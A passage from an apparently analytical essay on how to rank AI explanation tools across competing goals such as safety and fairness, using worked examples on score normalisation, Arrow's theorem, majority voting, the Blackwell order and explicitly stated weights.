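Privacy creates a more direct conflict. An expert wanted CK to receive other people's credit scores, which would have helped her check how the agency had treated her but reduced those people's privacy. Similarly, letting applicants ask unlimited questions about a lending model would help them look for discrimination, but could also teach them how to make a bad application look good. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave privacy and non-discrimination as an example of competing goals. They noted that people may have to settle such trade-offs case by case, even when both goals have exact definitions.

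### Adding up the scores

Suppose a bank ignores these difficulties and tries to combine its results anyway. It has tested two tools on safety, measured by how many extra model errors staff catch per 100, and on fairness, measured by how many percentage points the gap between two groups narrows:

| | Extra errors caught | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10 | 2 |
| Tool B | 6 | 4 |

Adding the raw numbers gives A the lead by 12 to 10. But the bank could just as well have measured the gap per thousand people, which would change 2 and 4 to 20 and 40 and put B ahead by 46 to 30. To avoid this, it divides each score by the best score for that goal and gives the goals equal weight:

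A = 10/10 + 2/4 = 1.5

B = 6/10 + 4/4 = 1.6

B now leads narrowly. If the bank gives safety a weight of *w* and fairness a weight of 1 − *w*, then A leads when

*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + (1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A modest disagreement about the importance of safety is therefore enough to change the winner.

The bank then tests tool C, which catches no extra errors but narrows the gap by 8 points. This raises the best fairness score to 8, so the totals become 1.25 for A, 1.1 for B and 1 for C. A now ranks above B, although neither tool has changed and C came last.

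Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B because dividing by the best score determines how many caught errors a percentage point of fairness is worth. Before C was added, a point of fairness added 1/4 to the total and a caught error added 1/10, so a point was worth 2.5 errors. With C in the comparison, a point adds only 1/8 and is worth 1.25 errors, although nobody at the bank decided to halve the value of fairness. A catches four more errors than B but gives up two points of fairness, so it ranks above B whenever a point is worth less than two errors.

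### What voting theory adds

Elections have a similar problem, since a new candidate can change which of two others wins. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies voting theory to benchmarks that rank AI models on many tasks, treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. If explanation methods were ranked this way, the goals would be the voters and the methods would be the candidates.

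The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent order for every possible set of votes. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the final order must rank that candidate higher. No single voter can dictate the result. The final order of any two candidates can depend only on how the voters rank those two. Benchmarks that count wins violate this last condition, which is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

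Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order P, Q, R, three rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. If we count how many rivals each model beats on each task, P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. Then a fourth model arrives and finishes immediately behind Q on every task. Q beats it nine times and P beats it only six times, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for P, but its rankings give 16.)

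Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply directly to the bank's scores. Zhang and Hardt point out that averaging scores has a related weakness, because the choice of scale is arbitrary and a task with widely spread scores can dominate the result. Using ranks instead wouldn't help the bank much, because A and B each win on one goal and so tie. With C included, all three tools tie with two wins each.

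To test how stable real rankings are, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models in each of 11 benchmarks that rank models by counting wins, then searched for the additional models that would most disrupt their order. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move a model by at least half the length of the ranking. These results are close to worst cases, since they chose the added models to disrupt the order. They also found that benchmarks were generally less stable when the rankings differed more between tasks. A combined ranking of methods for safety, fairness and accountability would probably be unstable too, if different methods do well on each.

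Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow*. They compare models two at a time and let the majority of metrics decide each comparison, so a third model can't affect the result between the first two. But the results can form a cycle. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. They tried different sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

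Circles can't occur if the rankings have enough structure. For example, rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is also odd and at least three, majority voting gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions.

Suppose a bank is choosing among a one-sentence reason, a ten-line list and a full report. Applicants do best with the sentence, then the list, then the report. Loan officers do best with the list, then the sentence, then the report. Auditors do best with the report, then the list, then the sentence. These rankings are single-peaked when the options are ordered by length, and in each pairwise comparison the list is better for two of the three groups.

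Gordienko and colleagues tested majority voting on many combinations of language models and metrics. It gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was consistent in every case when they used three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases when they used one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. When there is neither a consistent order nor an overall winner, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

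Majority voting does not reflect how much each group gains or loses. The list in the example would win even if the auditors found it almost useless. Majority voting also needs more than two goals. If a bank cares only about safety and fairness, two methods tie whenever one is better for safety and the other is better for fairness.

### Ranking within one goal

A bank could avoid these problems by ranking tools separately for each goal. Chen and colleagues compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. They want researchers to define uses narrowly before comparing methods, so they consider "debugging" too broad. Researchers could instead compare ways to detect whether a model relies on one object to recognise another that usually appears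 with it. Chen and colleagues would treat pairs of objects that rarely appear together as a separate problem.

Ranking methods separately for each goal produces many small rankings, each with little evidence behind it. Even a narrow goal may be too broad for a single ranking. In AuditBench, results for the same tools varied with how researchers had trained the models. A bank that can afford only one tool also has to choose between the best tool for safety and the best tool for fairness.

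A method can also rank first when none of the methods help. Saliency came first in the fox test with a score of exactly 1, which means it didn't help. A bank therefore needs to know how much each method helps, as well as how the methods rank.

### Reporting every result

Researchers could instead publish a profile of each method, with a separate result for each goal and no overall score. The criteria that Orgad and colleagues propose for different kinds of action would produce something like such a profile. Readers could still use profiles to rule out some methods. If a fourth tool caught five extra errors and narrowed the gap by three points, tool B would beat it on both measures, and nobody who cared about only these two goals would have a reason to choose the fourth tool.

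But A, B and C would all remain, because each beats the others on some goal. The bank still has to choose, and its managers may weigh the goals privately, without having to defend the weights. Profiles also make it easy for a company to advertise only its tool's best result.

### Better for every decision

Guo and colleagues describe a stricter basis for comparison, the *Blackwell order*. One source of information ranks above another only if an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with it on every possible decision about the same unknown fact. If R is the best achievable score and *u* is the utility function, then V₁ ranks at least as high as V₂ when

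Rᵤ(V₁) ≥ Rᵤ(V₂) for every *u*

Nobody has to choose a utility function or weights. Guo and colleagues cite a proof that it is enough to check a much simpler family of scoring rules instead of every *u*. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is ill, this means checking every probability threshold at which someone might change their decision.

The difficulty is that many pairs have no order. In the earlier biopsy example, 30% of patients were ill. A high scan, which 40% of patients had, meant a 60% chance of disease, and a low scan meant a 10% chance. Suppose a second test picks out 15% of patients, all of whom are ill, and leaves the others with a chance of about 18%. The gain from each test depends on the score for leaving a patient alone, which is also the chance of disease above which a biopsy is worthwhile:

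| Score for leaving a patient alone | Gain from the scan | Gain from the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.045 |

Neither test is better in every case. When missing a disease is very serious, as in the top row, the scan is better because it identifies people who can safely skip a biopsy. The second test never brings anyone's chance of disease below 15%, so everyone would still get a biopsy. When biopsies are hard to justify, the second test is better because only it can raise someone's chance of disease enough to warrant one.

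Comparing worst cases wouldn't separate these two tests either, because each has a threshold at which it is worth nothing.

Even when the Blackwell order ranks two methods, the ranking may be wrong for real users. A complete list of influential inputs ranks at least as high as its first three entries, because anyone with the complete list can read off the first three. But a doctor with one minute to spare may do better with the short version. And if the ideal reasoner already sees the model's inputs and prediction, all post-hoc explanations rank equally, because none adds information.

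The order also applies to only one unknown at a time. A tool that is better for every decision about who is ill may not be better for finding out whether a model discriminates. Researchers would have to show that separately, and a gap between groups is hard to fit into the calculation.

### Stating the weights

The remaining option is to accept that combining goals requires a judgement and to publish that judgement. The bank should state its exchange rate in real units, such as 2.5 caught errors per percentage point, so that the rate doesn't depend on which tools it happened to test. At that rate, A's total is 10 + 5 = 15 caught errors, B's is 6 + 10 = 16, and C's is 0 + 20 = 20. C ranks first, and B stays ahead of A whether or not C is included.

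People who reject this rate can replace it with their own. The bank could make this easier by reporting the rates at which the ranking changes. With these figures, A is best for anyone who values a percentage point at less than about 1.7 errors, and C is best for anyone who values it at more. B never comes first, although it beats A at rates above two.

A ranking based on stated weights isn't neutral, because someone has to choose the weights. Surveys like the one by Liao and colleagues could help, but they asked about properties of explanations, and people may not know how they would trade caught errors against a narrower gap. Averaging everyone's answers would also hide disagreements between applicants and lenders, who face different losses.

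Combining scores for different goals with fixed weights also assumes that a high enough score on one goal can always make up for a low score on another. A lender that must give refused applicants its real reasons can't make up for false ones by catching more errors. It would first have to discard the methods that fall below a minimum standard of faithfulness, then apply its weights to the rest.
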